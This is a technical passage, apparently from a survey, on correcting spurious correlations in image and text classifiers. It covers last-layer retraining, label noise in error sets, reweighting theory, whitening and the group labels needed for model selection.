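With five neighbours, the exact probability of a wrong vote is 0.9% at $p = 10\%$ and 16% at $p = 30\%$. With 21 neighbours, the probability at $p = 30\%$ falls to 2.6%. But a larger $k$ also brings in less similar examples, which may belong to the other class.

In the worked example, a vote of five would reduce the share of wrong labels from 10% to 0.9%. The error set would then contain about 567 people, 53% of them from the minority, which is close to the original 61%.

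This calculation assumes that minority examples mostly have neighbours of their own class. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 8,276 men who are not blond. If the features reflect gender more strongly than hair colour, most of a blond man's neighbours may be men who are not blond. The vote would then relabel him "not blond". The biased model probably also predicts "not blond", so he would drop out of the error set and the correction would no longer help him.

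In experiments by Stromberg and colleagues, the vote made RAD and SELF much more robust to random label flips, and they report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy over a broad range of noise rates. SELF with the vote still varied widely between runs on CelebA, possibly because it may have refit the head on very few examples. When Stromberg and colleagues tuned SELF for CelebA in their earlier paper, they tried 2, 20 and 100 examples, few enough that one or two wrong labels could matter.

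### Selecting examples without using their labels

Oh and colleagues avoid the error set altogether. Their method, END (entropy-based debiasing), selects the examples about which a first model is most uncertain. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $q_c(x)$, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(x) = -\sum_c q_c(x)\,\log q_c(x)$$

which is largest when all classes are equally likely. This formula does not contain the recorded label, so flipping an example's label cannot change its score unless the model has learned from the flip. To prevent such learning, Oh and colleagues train the first model with a noise-robust loss. They also penalise overconfident predictions and average the predictions from several points in training. A second network then trains on the full dataset with extra copies of the selected examples.

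In a simple linear model with many features, the most uncertain examples provably tend to be those whose usual cues are misleading or weak. These examples are no more likely to be mislabelled than any others, whereas high-loss examples are. But a real network can be confidently wrong about a blond man, and END then fails to select him because the prediction has low entropy. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, the minority groups made up as much as 30% of the selected examples, compared with 5% of the training data.

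Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose another alternative, POTER. It compares the training data with a small reference set that has correct class and group labels, such as water birds on land and land birds on water. For each training example, the algorithm computes a number $f_i$, which indicates how much harder it would be to transform the training distribution into the reference distribution if that example had more weight. It then sets

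$$w_i \;\propto\; e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. If a land bird on land has the label "water bird", the algorithm compares it with reference images of water birds on land. It looks unlike them, so it gets little weight.

Jo and colleagues also tested the neighbour vote with wrong labels present throughout training, where they affected the features too. This was a harder test than that of Stromberg and colleagues, who flipped labels only after training the base network on clean ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different shares of flipped labels. The figures for END come from Oh and colleagues.

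| Method | Dataset | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD with neighbour vote | Waterbirds | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | Waterbirds | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | Waterbirds | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| RAD with neighbour vote | CelebA | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| END | CelebA | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| POTER | CelebA | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

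The vote prevents the collapse to zero, but RAD is still sensitive to noise. Jo and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, so a different number of neighbours might have done better at the higher noise rates. On CivilComments, the vote brought little benefit. With 30% noise, worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 63.3% for automatic feature reweighting without label repair. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, where the main imbalance is between civil and toxic comments, so most of the gain comes from balancing the classes.

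END hardly loses accuracy as the noise increases, but it starts lower. On clean Waterbirds data it is eight points behind the repaired RAD, and at 10% noise it is still behind SSA (87.2%), which infers the training groups from a small labelled set. On clean CelebA data, END is about as good as Just Train Twice and RAD. It also requires training two whole networks, so it loses the main practical advantage of a last-layer correction.

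POTER does best in most of these comparisons, but its reference set provides information that an error set lacks. On Waterbirds the set contains 599 group-labelled images, although about 60 were enough for 89.8% on clean data. The reference labels need not be perfect either, since worst-group accuracy was 82.5% with 30% of them flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) similarly reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the class labels outside its group-labelled set were wrong. Jo and colleagues state that their theory describes how the weights are constructed and does not guarantee the accuracy of a classifier trained with them. Stromberg and colleagues also needed correctly labelled validation data to choose their settings.

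### When labels are wrong more often for one group

Real labelling mistakes may depend on who is being labelled, although it is convenient to assume that labels flip at random. For example, annotators might overlook blond hair more often in men, or a company might have recorded qualified women as unsuitable in past hiring decisions.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 30% of the minority's labels are wrong and all other labels are correct. The error set then has 460 members instead of 490, and the minority makes up 59% of it instead of 61%. A developer would not suspect a problem from either figure, but 60 of the 270 minority members in the set have the wrong label. Another 90 mislabelled members are missing from the set because the model's wrong prediction matches the wrong label.

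The neighbour vote is vulnerable to this kind of noise because wrong labels cluster in feature space. If all the neighbours of a water bird on land belong to its own group, the vote starts to fail when half of the group's labels are wrong. If only 80% do and the rest are correctly labelled land birds, the vote fails when more than 37.5% of the group's labels are wrong, since $0.8 \times (1-0.375) = 0.5$.

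Jo and colleagues tested this case by flipping labels only in the minority groups, which are birds on mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The columns show the share of those labels that they flipped.

| Method | Dataset | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD with neighbour vote | Waterbirds | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
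| POTER | Waterbirds | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| RAD with neighbour vote | CelebA | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| POTER | CelebA | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

The sharp drop on Waterbirds between 30% and 50% fits the calculation above, and very few wrong labels are enough to cause it. The two minority groups have 240 training images, so at 40% about 96 of the 4,795 training labels are wrong, or 2%. These errors reduced worst-group accuracy to 52.9%, whereas flipping about 1,440 labels at random across all groups left it at 68.9%. A low overall rate of labelling errors is therefore weak evidence that a two-stage correction is safe to use.

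At 60%, most of the labels in the affected groups are wrong, so a method that has only the inputs and those labels probably can't recover the correct ones. POTER can because its reference set has correct labels for the same groups. Any set of inputs and recorded labels is consistent with all the labels being correct, so only outside information, such as a trusted sample or knowledge of how people made the labels, can reveal that one group's labels are systematically wrong. A fairness guarantee therefore has to include an assumption about the labels.

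Research on tabular data points to similar difficulties. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, added label errors that favoured or disadvantaged one group, then compared six correction methods. The method that reduced discrimination the most produced less accurate classifiers. It gives each example the label typical of its clusters, much like the neighbour vote. A hybrid of clustering and two further models offered the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. *GFLC* (2025), which presents a correction method for group-dependent label errors, reviews earlier evidence that enforcing equal outcomes on wrong labels can lower accuracy even for groups whose own labels are correct. Some fairness algorithms produced more biased models than ordinary training did.

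### Wrong group labels

RAD was a response to a different problem, in which the class labels are correct but the group labels are not. In the paper that introduced it, Stromberg and colleagues analyse what happens to group balancing when each attribute label flips with probability $p$. As before, each minority group has a share $\pi_0$ of the data and each majority group $\tfrac12 - \pi_0$. The share of examples that appear to belong to one minority group is then

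$$\tilde\pi_0 = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right)$$

With $\pi_0 = 2\%$ and $p = 5\%$, this is 4.3%, and fewer than half of those examples really belong to the group. After downsampling to apparently equal groups, the true share of each minority group is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\tilde\pi_0} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac12 - \tilde\pi_0\right)}$$

This share would be 25% without errors, but it is 11% with 5% errors and 7% with 10% errors. Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ increases. At $p = 50\%$ it is the same as for an unweighted head. Their proof uses assumptions like those of the theorem on balanced heads, but allows more general symmetric distributions in place of normal ones.

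RAD's first stage does not use group labels, so errors in them do not affect it as long as the developer has a clean set for choosing the settings. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of RAD and group upweighting as the share of wrong attribute labels varies.

| Dataset | Upweighting, 0% wrong | Upweighting, 10% wrong | Upweighting, 20% wrong | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
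| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 95.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.6% |

On CelebA, MultiNLI and Coloured MNIST, upweighting is better than RAD when the group labels are correct, but RAD is better when 10% of them are wrong, though only barely on Coloured MNIST. According to the paper's abstract, 5% is enough on several datasets. On CelebA with 5% errors, RAD did beat upweighting, but downsampling, at 84.1%, was still slightly ahead of RAD. Errors make almost no difference on Waterbirds and CivilComments, because the attribute is already roughly balanced in the data used for refitting.

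Assuming that attribute labels are flipped at random may again be too optimistic. Delzer and Bender inferred group labels with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's prediction. The labels became less accurate as the spurious attribute became more complex. In the worst case, only 20% of the examples that SpRAy assigned to a minority group had the correct attribute label. Balancing the data with such labels would give most of that group's extra weight to examples that do not belong to it.

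## Reweighting the data and refitting the last layer

Suppose the first stage has worked perfectly, so every label is correct and the algorithm has found exactly the right examples. The second stage then refits the last layer with more weight on those examples. How much this helps depends largely on the number of retraining examples per feature. When there are many, the example weights control how errors are distributed across groups, but when there are so few that the last layer can fit every example, the weights may make no difference.

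### What the weights change

The second stage minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the retraining examples, in which a weight of 4 has the same effect as four copies of the example. Weighting changes the head only where examples conflict. Suppose that 10 blond men and 30 non-blond men have the same features, and that the head can set its score for these features freely. Without weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives "blond" a probability of 25%, so it answers "not blond" for all 40. If each blond man has a weight of 4, the blond men count as 40 examples against 30, so the probability rises to 57% and the model answers "blond" for every man. It now misclassifies the 30 non-blond men instead of the 10 blond men.

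With unlimited data, the weights determine how every conflict of this kind is resolved. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains that, in this case, weights inversely proportional to class size optimise balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the class accuracies.

### When the head can fit every example

If a head can fit all the retraining examples at once, training does not have to trade errors on some for errors on others, so reweighting the examples need not change the result. Take two examples with features $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, whose scores should be $1$ and $-1$. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts here from a head whose coefficients are all zero. Under squared loss, each step adds a multiple of $x_1$ and a multiple of $x_2$, so the head always has the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. The only head of this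 form that gives both scores correctly is $x_1 - x_2 = (1,-1,0)$. Giving the second example a hundred times more weight changes the path gradient descent takes but not the head it reaches.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved this in general (ERM is empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training). Their result for linear models needs the following conditions:

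- The feature vectors of the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many features as examples.
- The weight of each example is fixed, or settles at a positive value during training.
- The learning rate is small, and training continues until the loss approaches zero.
- There is no penalty on large weights in the head.

Weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point then end at the same head. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that linear independence also ensures that some head classifies every example correctly, whatever the labels.

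With the logistic loss, which is more common for classification, the head's weights grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin head, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The example weights do not affect this limit because the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$ when an example's score $m$ in favour of the right class is large. Multiplying that loss by 10 has the same effect as lowering $m$ by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which becomes negligible as $m$ grows. Xu and colleagues proved the result for fixed weights in 2021, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025). Zhai and colleagues extended it to changing weights, which covers methods such as group DRO.

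As a demonstration, they trained a linear model with 784 inputs on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, group weighting and group DRO all produced the same model. Adding a penalty on large weights changed this only when the penalty was strong enough that the model no longer fitted the training data perfectly. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, where a penalty can change the outcome substantially only if it noticeably worsens the fit.

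The theorem doesn't apply to downsampling, because removing examples amounts to giving them a weight of zero. It doesn't apply to SELF either, since SELF refits the head on the selected examples alone. Changing the loss is another way to avoid the theorem's result. Zhai and colleagues mention losses that demand a larger margin for smaller groups, and losses that shrink more slowly than $e^{-m}$, so that the weights keep their influence.

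### Why weights still matter in practice

Last-layer retraining often falls outside the theorem's conditions, so the large gains from reweighting on the benchmarks need not contradict it. Hill and colleagues refitted heads with 2,048 features on half of CelebA's validation set, about 9,930 photographs, which is far too many for the feature vectors to be linearly independent. For Waterbirds they used a fifth of the training set, about 960 images, whose feature vectors may well be linearly independent.

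Training also stops long before the head reaches its limit. Hill and colleagues found that their heads still differed clearly from the max-margin head after ten times the usual number of training steps. Theory predicts this slow convergence, since the worst-case error after $t$ steps shrinks only like $\log\log t / \log t$.

Before that limit, weights can help considerably. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by about step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting removes the delay for rare classes and leaves the final result unchanged. Both the experiment and the model train the features together with the head,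 so they are only a rough guide to refitting a head on frozen features.

If the benefit of reweighting depends on stopping training early, the developer also has to choose when to stop. Zhai and colleagues also cite evidence that, in real applications, reweighting does not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

### How the right weight depends on the amount of data

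Many retraining sets lie between the two extremes, with more examples than features but not vastly more. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues calculate the right weight for this case. They assume two classes whose features follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and unit variance in every direction. The length of $\mu$ is the signal strength $s$. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the smaller class, $\pi_-$ that of the larger one, and

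$$\delta = \frac{\text{number of features}}{\text{number of retraining examples}}$$

If the head minimises squared loss and both numbers are large, the two classes have equal error rates when each example of the smaller class has the weight

$$\tilde\rho \;=\; \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

and each example of the larger class has a weight of one. The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second is a correction for limited data, which vanishes as $\delta$ approaches zero.

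Suppose the smaller class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples for every feature, so $\pi_+ = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$. The usual weight is 4, and the equalising weight is

$$4 + 3 \times \frac{0.2}{0.4 - 0.2} = 7$$

Solving their equations for a signal strength of 2 gives these error rates:

| Method | Smaller class, unlimited data | Larger class, unlimited data | Smaller class, $\delta = 0.2$ | Larger class, $\delta = 0.2$ |
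|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 6.3% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Weight 7 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Downsampling | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

A weight of 7 equalises the errors with limited data but overcorrects with unlimited data. Stromberg and colleagues say it strongly outperforms the usual weight of 4 at $\delta = 0.2$, but by their equations it lowers the error in the worse class by only about 0.1 points and raises the error in the larger class by 1.4 points. The usual weight already gives most of the improvement over no weights. No weight gets close to the 2.3% error possible with unlimited data, because limited data also makes the direction of the boundary less accurate. Downsampling equalises the errors at a much higher level because it throws away 60% of the examples.

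The equalising weight also minimises worst-class error if extra weight on a class always lowers that class's error and raises the other's. This assumption fails when the classes are far apart. In the example, once $s$ exceeds about 3.6, an unweighted head has a lower worst-class error than a head trained with the equalising weight, although both errors are then below 0.2%.

### When no weight is enough

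The formula for $\tilde\rho$ works only if $\delta < 2\pi_+$. As $\delta$ approaches this limit, the weight needed to equalise the errors grows without bound. Beyond the limit, the smaller class has the higher error rate at every weight.

Leverage explains the limit. In a squared-loss fit, each example has a leverage between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the head follows that example's own label. The leverages add up to the number of features. The equations of Stromberg and colleagues imply that each class accounts for half of this total when the errors are equal. Since no example can contribute more than 1, equal errors require the smaller class to have more examples than half the number of features. More weight cannot make up for a shortage of examples, because it mainly makes the head follow the same few examples more closely.

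For a head with 2,048 features, the smaller class therefore needs more than 1,024 examples. If it makes up 20% of the data, the retraining set needs more than 5,120 examples in total. The table shows the equalising weight and the resulting error rates, again with a signal strength of 2.

| Retraining examples | In the smaller class | $\delta$ | Equalising weight | Error in each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
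| 102,400 | 20,480 | 0.02 | 4.2 | 2.5% |
| 20,480 | 4,096 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.6% |
| 10,240 | 2,048 | 0.2 | 7 | 5.5% |
| 6,827 | 1,365 | 0.3 | 13 | 8.4% |
| 5,120 or fewer | 1,024 or fewer | 0.4 or more | None | Unequal |

Near the limit, a small change in the amount of data requires a large change in the weight. A developer who takes the weight from a similar project with more data could therefore set it much too low.

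### Equal classes can hide unequal groups

The theorem covers two classes with normally distributed features, but a two-stage correction aims to help groups within those classes. CelebA's test set has 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. If a classifier misclassified 149 of the women and 117 of the men, its error rate for blond people would be 10%. Even if its error rate for people who are not blond were also 10%, making the two classes equal, its accuracy on blond men would be only 35%.

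Stromberg and colleagues say that group weights fit into their general framework, but they derive the formula only for classes. They suggest that a more sophisticated mixture of distributions could help explain imbalanced learning with spurious correlations. A group can also be far smaller than its class. Half of CelebA's validation set contains about 1,530 blond people, above the threshold of 1,024, but only 91 of them are men.

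### Testing the weight on images

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-34 with squared loss, varying the number of validation images. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the people have it. The others each used two classes of small photographs from CIFAR-10, with one class made artificially rare.

Most of the network's features carried little information, so the researchers calculated $\delta$ from the number of independent directions in feature space that captured 99% of the variance, rather than from the full number of features. There were three such directions for CelebA and two for distinguishing aeroplanes from trucks.

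With only 20 retraining images from CelebA, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual ratio of 3.8, and the higher weight led to a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the formula and the usual ratio give nearly the same weight, but neither was the best, possibly because the validation and test images differ slightly. For aeroplanes and trucks, the formula predicted the best weight quite well, but the results were noisy because a sample of 20 contained only one or two aeroplanes.

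In a test of telling deer from horses, the rarer class made up 17% of the data and there were nine effective dimensions. With 20 images, $\delta$ is 0.45, above the limit of 0.34, so no weight should equalise the error rates, and none of the weights tried, up to 60, did so.

These results support the theory's main prediction, that the weight should be larger when data is scarce. But the formula is hard to use without knowing the effective number of dimensions. For blond hair on half of CelebA's validation set, it gives a weight of about 15 if all 2,048 features are counted, but 5.5 if only a handful of dimensions matter. Stromberg and colleagues call their way of counting dimensions rather heuristic and hope to replace it with a more principled one.

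### Why refitting helps

Fitting a new head can improve worst-group accuracy even without reweighting the data or using group labels. Hill and colleagues initially suspected that neural collapse was the reason, since the majority group would dominate each class average and bias the original head. Features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a head fitted to them might approach a fairer max-margin solution.

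Their experiments did not support this explanation. The features had still not collapsed after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and the new heads were far from the max-margin solution. A group's smallest margin in the retraining data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds, around 0.5 in CelebA, and close to zero in CivilComments.

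The balance of groups explained the results much better. A new head beat ordinary training only when its retraining set was better balanced than the original training set. When the retraining set was less balanced, accuracy tended to fall. Extra data cannot explain this pattern, because Hill and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and gave the ordinarily trained models the held-out data too.

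For a given balance, refitting and ordinary training also had similar worst-group accuracy. The correlation between the two averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 depending on the balance of the retraining set. Worst-group accuracy generally improved with more balance, but on MultiNLI it fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

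If balance is the main cause, a correct error set helps because it makes the effective mixture of groups more equal. Hill and colleagues do not explain how a more equal mixture shifts a head from spurious features to core ones.

### What class balancing achieves

Developers usually have class labels even when they lack group labels, so they can at least give every class the same total weight. This also changes the mixture of groups, as the table shows for CelebA's validation set.

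| Group | Share without weights | Share with balanced classes | Share with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 43.0% | 25.4% | 25% |
| Men, not blond | 41.7% | 24.6% | 25% |
| Blond women | 14.5% | 47.0% | 25% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% |

Non-blond men outnumber blond men by 45 to 1 in the original data, but after class balancing they have only eight times the total weight. Training therefore pushes the head less strongly toward predicting "not blond" for every man. This helps to explain why LaBonte and colleagues got most of the improvement on CelebA from balancing the classes alone. But blond women still have 16 times the total weight of blond men, since class balancing multiplies both by the same factor. In the reweighted data, 65% of the women and 11% of the men are blond, so gender still helps predict hair color.

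Class balancing can also make the mixture of groups worse. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 184 on water. If a developer randomly discards land birds until there are as many as water birds, only about 56 land birds on water remain. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing does nothing. Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training was more robust on this dataset than any refitted version.

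They argue that some earlier results made class-balanced refitting look better than it is. On Waterbirds, the retraining data came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks had been trained with a form of class balancing that lowered their worst-group accuracy, which left more room for improvement. When class weighting had produced a very poor CelebA network, refitting the head on class-balanced data brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best class-balanced network. The same reasoning applies to automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues describe as implicit group balancing.

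The method of balancing the data also matters. On CelebA, deep feature reweighting consistently worked better when Hill and colleagues equalised the groups by discarding examples (downsampling) than when they used weights or repeated examples. The Gaussian theory predicts the opposite ranking for classes. One possible reason is that a head with 2,048 features can fit 91 blond men almost perfectly, after which their weight has little effect, while discarding examples from the other groups still changes what the head learns. The predicted advantage of weights over downsampling therefore does not carry over reliably to small groups on real data.

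### Whitening the features

The scale of the features affects a new head, as do the weights on the examples. Suppose a core feature takes the values $1$ and $-1$, and a spurious feature takes the values $5$ and $-5$. To produce a score of $1$, the head needs a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.2 on the spurious one. The max-margin head minimises the sum of the squared weights, and using the core feature adds 1 to that sum, while using the spurious one adds only 0.04. The head may therefore rely on the spurious feature for most examples and fit the exceptions with irrelevant features.

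Holstege and colleagues show that this preference applies to any direction in which the features vary a lot. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance in direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, then

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A head needs only a small weight to use a feature direction with high variance, which biases it toward such directions. This bias also affects heads fitted with a penalty on the squared weights. Whitening removes it by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have unit variance, and it needs no group labels.

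In a simple model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many irrelevant ones, Holstege and colleagues prove that the max-margin head relies mostly on the core feature after whitening. With settings like those in their simulation, where the spurious attribute matches the class 90% of the time, the theorem gives a weight of 0.97 on the core feature and 0.02 on the spurious one, measured on a common scale. The proof requires more irrelevant features than examples. When there are nearly as many examples as irrelevant features, plain whitening greatly magnifies some of the noise and performs badly, so the researchers adjust the estimated variances before whitening real features.

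On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced head by 13.5 percentage points. The gain was also statistically significant on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Combined with deep feature reweighting or automatic feature reweighting, whitening improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the two reweighting methods had already reduced reliance on high-variance features in those datasets.

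The heads fitted after whitening relied on directions with much lower variance than before. Counting only the directions that capture 99% of the variance when choosing example weights may therefore leave out core features.

Whitening helps with spurious correlations only if the spurious features are the high-variance ones, and Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always the case. They advise developers to evaluate the method in the setting where they plan to use it. The two-attribute example also applies to whitening, because it uses no information about which attribute to protect.

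## How the corrected model is chosen and scored

A two-stage correction produces one new head for every combination of settings. For the early-stopping version of SELF, LaBonte and colleagues searched over three sizes of retraining set, three learning rates and three stopping points, which makes 27 candidates per dataset. To choose among them, the developer needs a score, which depends on which groups someone has named and labelled.

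### Group labels for choosing the settings

LaBonte and colleagues say that their approach needs no group labels "other than for model selection". They split the validation set in two, take the retraining examples from one half, and use the group labels in the other half to choose the candidate model with the highest worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the second half has about 9,900 photographs with gender labels. Stromberg and colleagues also chose RAD's settings on labelled validation data, and their neighbour vote does not remove the need for such data.

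Choosing a model without group labels can result in poor worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings of Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was half what it was when they chose them using group labels.

SELF may need very few group labels. LaBonte and colleagues report that it still performed well when they kept only 1% of them, which left 99 photographs for CelebA and 6 for Waterbirds. A random sample of 99 CelebA photographs contains about one blond man on average, and none 40% of the time, so it provides very little information about accuracy on blond men. SELF probably performed well because it is not very sensitive to its settings on these benchmarks, which is how LaBonte and colleagues interpret the result. A developer would need group labels to find out whether this is also true on a new task.

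### Two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender tested deep feature reweighting and four other corrections on small datasets. For most of their tasks they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with 1% of the images in each minority group. Each minority group therefore had eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The symmetric version of a dataset has a minority group in every class, while the asymmetric version has a minority group in only one. The exception is Follicles, a medical collection of 1,507 microscope images, which they used unchanged.

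Suppose a candidate model's true accuracy on a minority group is 40%, and the validation set has only two images from that group. The model has a 16% chance of classifying both correctly. If a developer compares 20 such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 97%. Real candidates make similar errors because they share most of a network, so the true chance is lower, but a long search still favours models that score well by chance.

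The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test sets before and after deep feature reweighting with true group labels. The test sets are much larger than the validation sets, except for Follicles, where both have about 150 images.

| Task | Spurious attribute | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: is a small square bright? | Background brightness | Symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% |
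| Squares | Background brightness | Asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | Symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| Blond hair | Gender | Asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17: does tissue contain cancer? | Hospital | Symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% |
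| Follicles: is the follicle growing? | Size | Original | 48.1% | 70.8% |

The decline on symmetric Blond amounts to four of the 165 test photographs in the smallest group, so it may be noise. But on asymmetric Smiling, the corrected model still misclassified nearly everyone in the worst group.

Poor selection cannot explain most of this, because deep feature reweighting left little to select except the number of training passes. The refitting data were a bigger problem. Delzer and Bender had only eight images per group, taken from the network's own training images so that every method would start from the same network and data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, which left almost no loss to correct and, they acknowledge, probably made the method less effective. Similarly, LaBonte and colleagues found that on the standard benchmarks, refitting a class-balanced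 head on images the network had already seen changed worst-group accuracy by less than two points. On Follicles, where there were 93 images per group and the network misclassified 18% of them, the correction gained 23 points.

The frozen features were not the main obstacle on Smiling. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, another method in the study, also refitted only the last layer, but it used a training set enlarged with artificial images and reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Smiling.

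The effects of poor selection are clearest for methods with more settings. One such method removes the direction associated with the spurious attribute from the features at a chosen layer. On asymmetric Blond, the first layer scored best on the validation images, but the sixth gave the best test results. On Follicles, the chosen model had an average group accuracy of 76.6%, while a candidate that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. For another method, with group labels from the clustering tool SpRAy, choosing by validation score on Follicles was little better than choosing at random.

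Even without a search, the validation score could be far from the test score. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

Delzer and Bender suggest that poor selection hurt deep feature reweighting and group DRO less because these methods have few settings. Delzer and Bender did not test a two-stage correction. RAD has at least two settings, the strength of the penalty and the weight $\lambda$, so poor selection might hurt it more.

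### Choosing without group labels

One way to avoid the problem is to fix all the settings in advance. LaBonte and colleagues did this with a new head that balances only the classes. Its worst-group accuracy was about the same as deep feature reweighting's on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but 13 points lower on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI.

They also tried it without extra data, by holding back 5% of the training set for the new head. The table compares this with class-balanced training of the whole network on all the training data.

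| Dataset | Whole network | New head on held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 63.0% |

The results in the last column are the best of four splits, so they may be slightly optimistic. They also show the difficulty with fixed settings, since the method helped on three datasets and did harm on the fourth, and a developer without group labels could not have told which case applied.

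Counterfactual knowledge distillation has its own score, which needs no group labels. An algorithm changes each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If the model relies on the watermark, the algorithm may alter the watermark and leave the mouth alone, in which case the teacher will judge that the true class is the same. The score is the share of altered images whose true class has changed, according to the teacher. With this score, the method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But on asymmetric Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method therefore replaces group labels with another source of outside information.

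A developer could also train a second model to predict the missing group labels. In the invented test set from the beginning, the hair colour classifier recognises 92% of 1,400 blond women and 40% of 100 blond men. Suppose a gender classifier is wrong about 2% of each group. It will label 98 of the men and 28 of the women as men. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, the hair colour classifier's accuracy on these 126 people is 52%, which is 12 points higher than its true accuracy on blond men.

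Which people the gender classifier gets wrong matters as much as how many. If it made the same 30 mistakes but all of them on men, its group of "men" would contain no women, and the estimate would be correct, at 40%. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) describes a general result from earlier work that, for a fixed number of errors, the best attribute predictor for estimating unfairness is the one whose errors are most unequally distributed.

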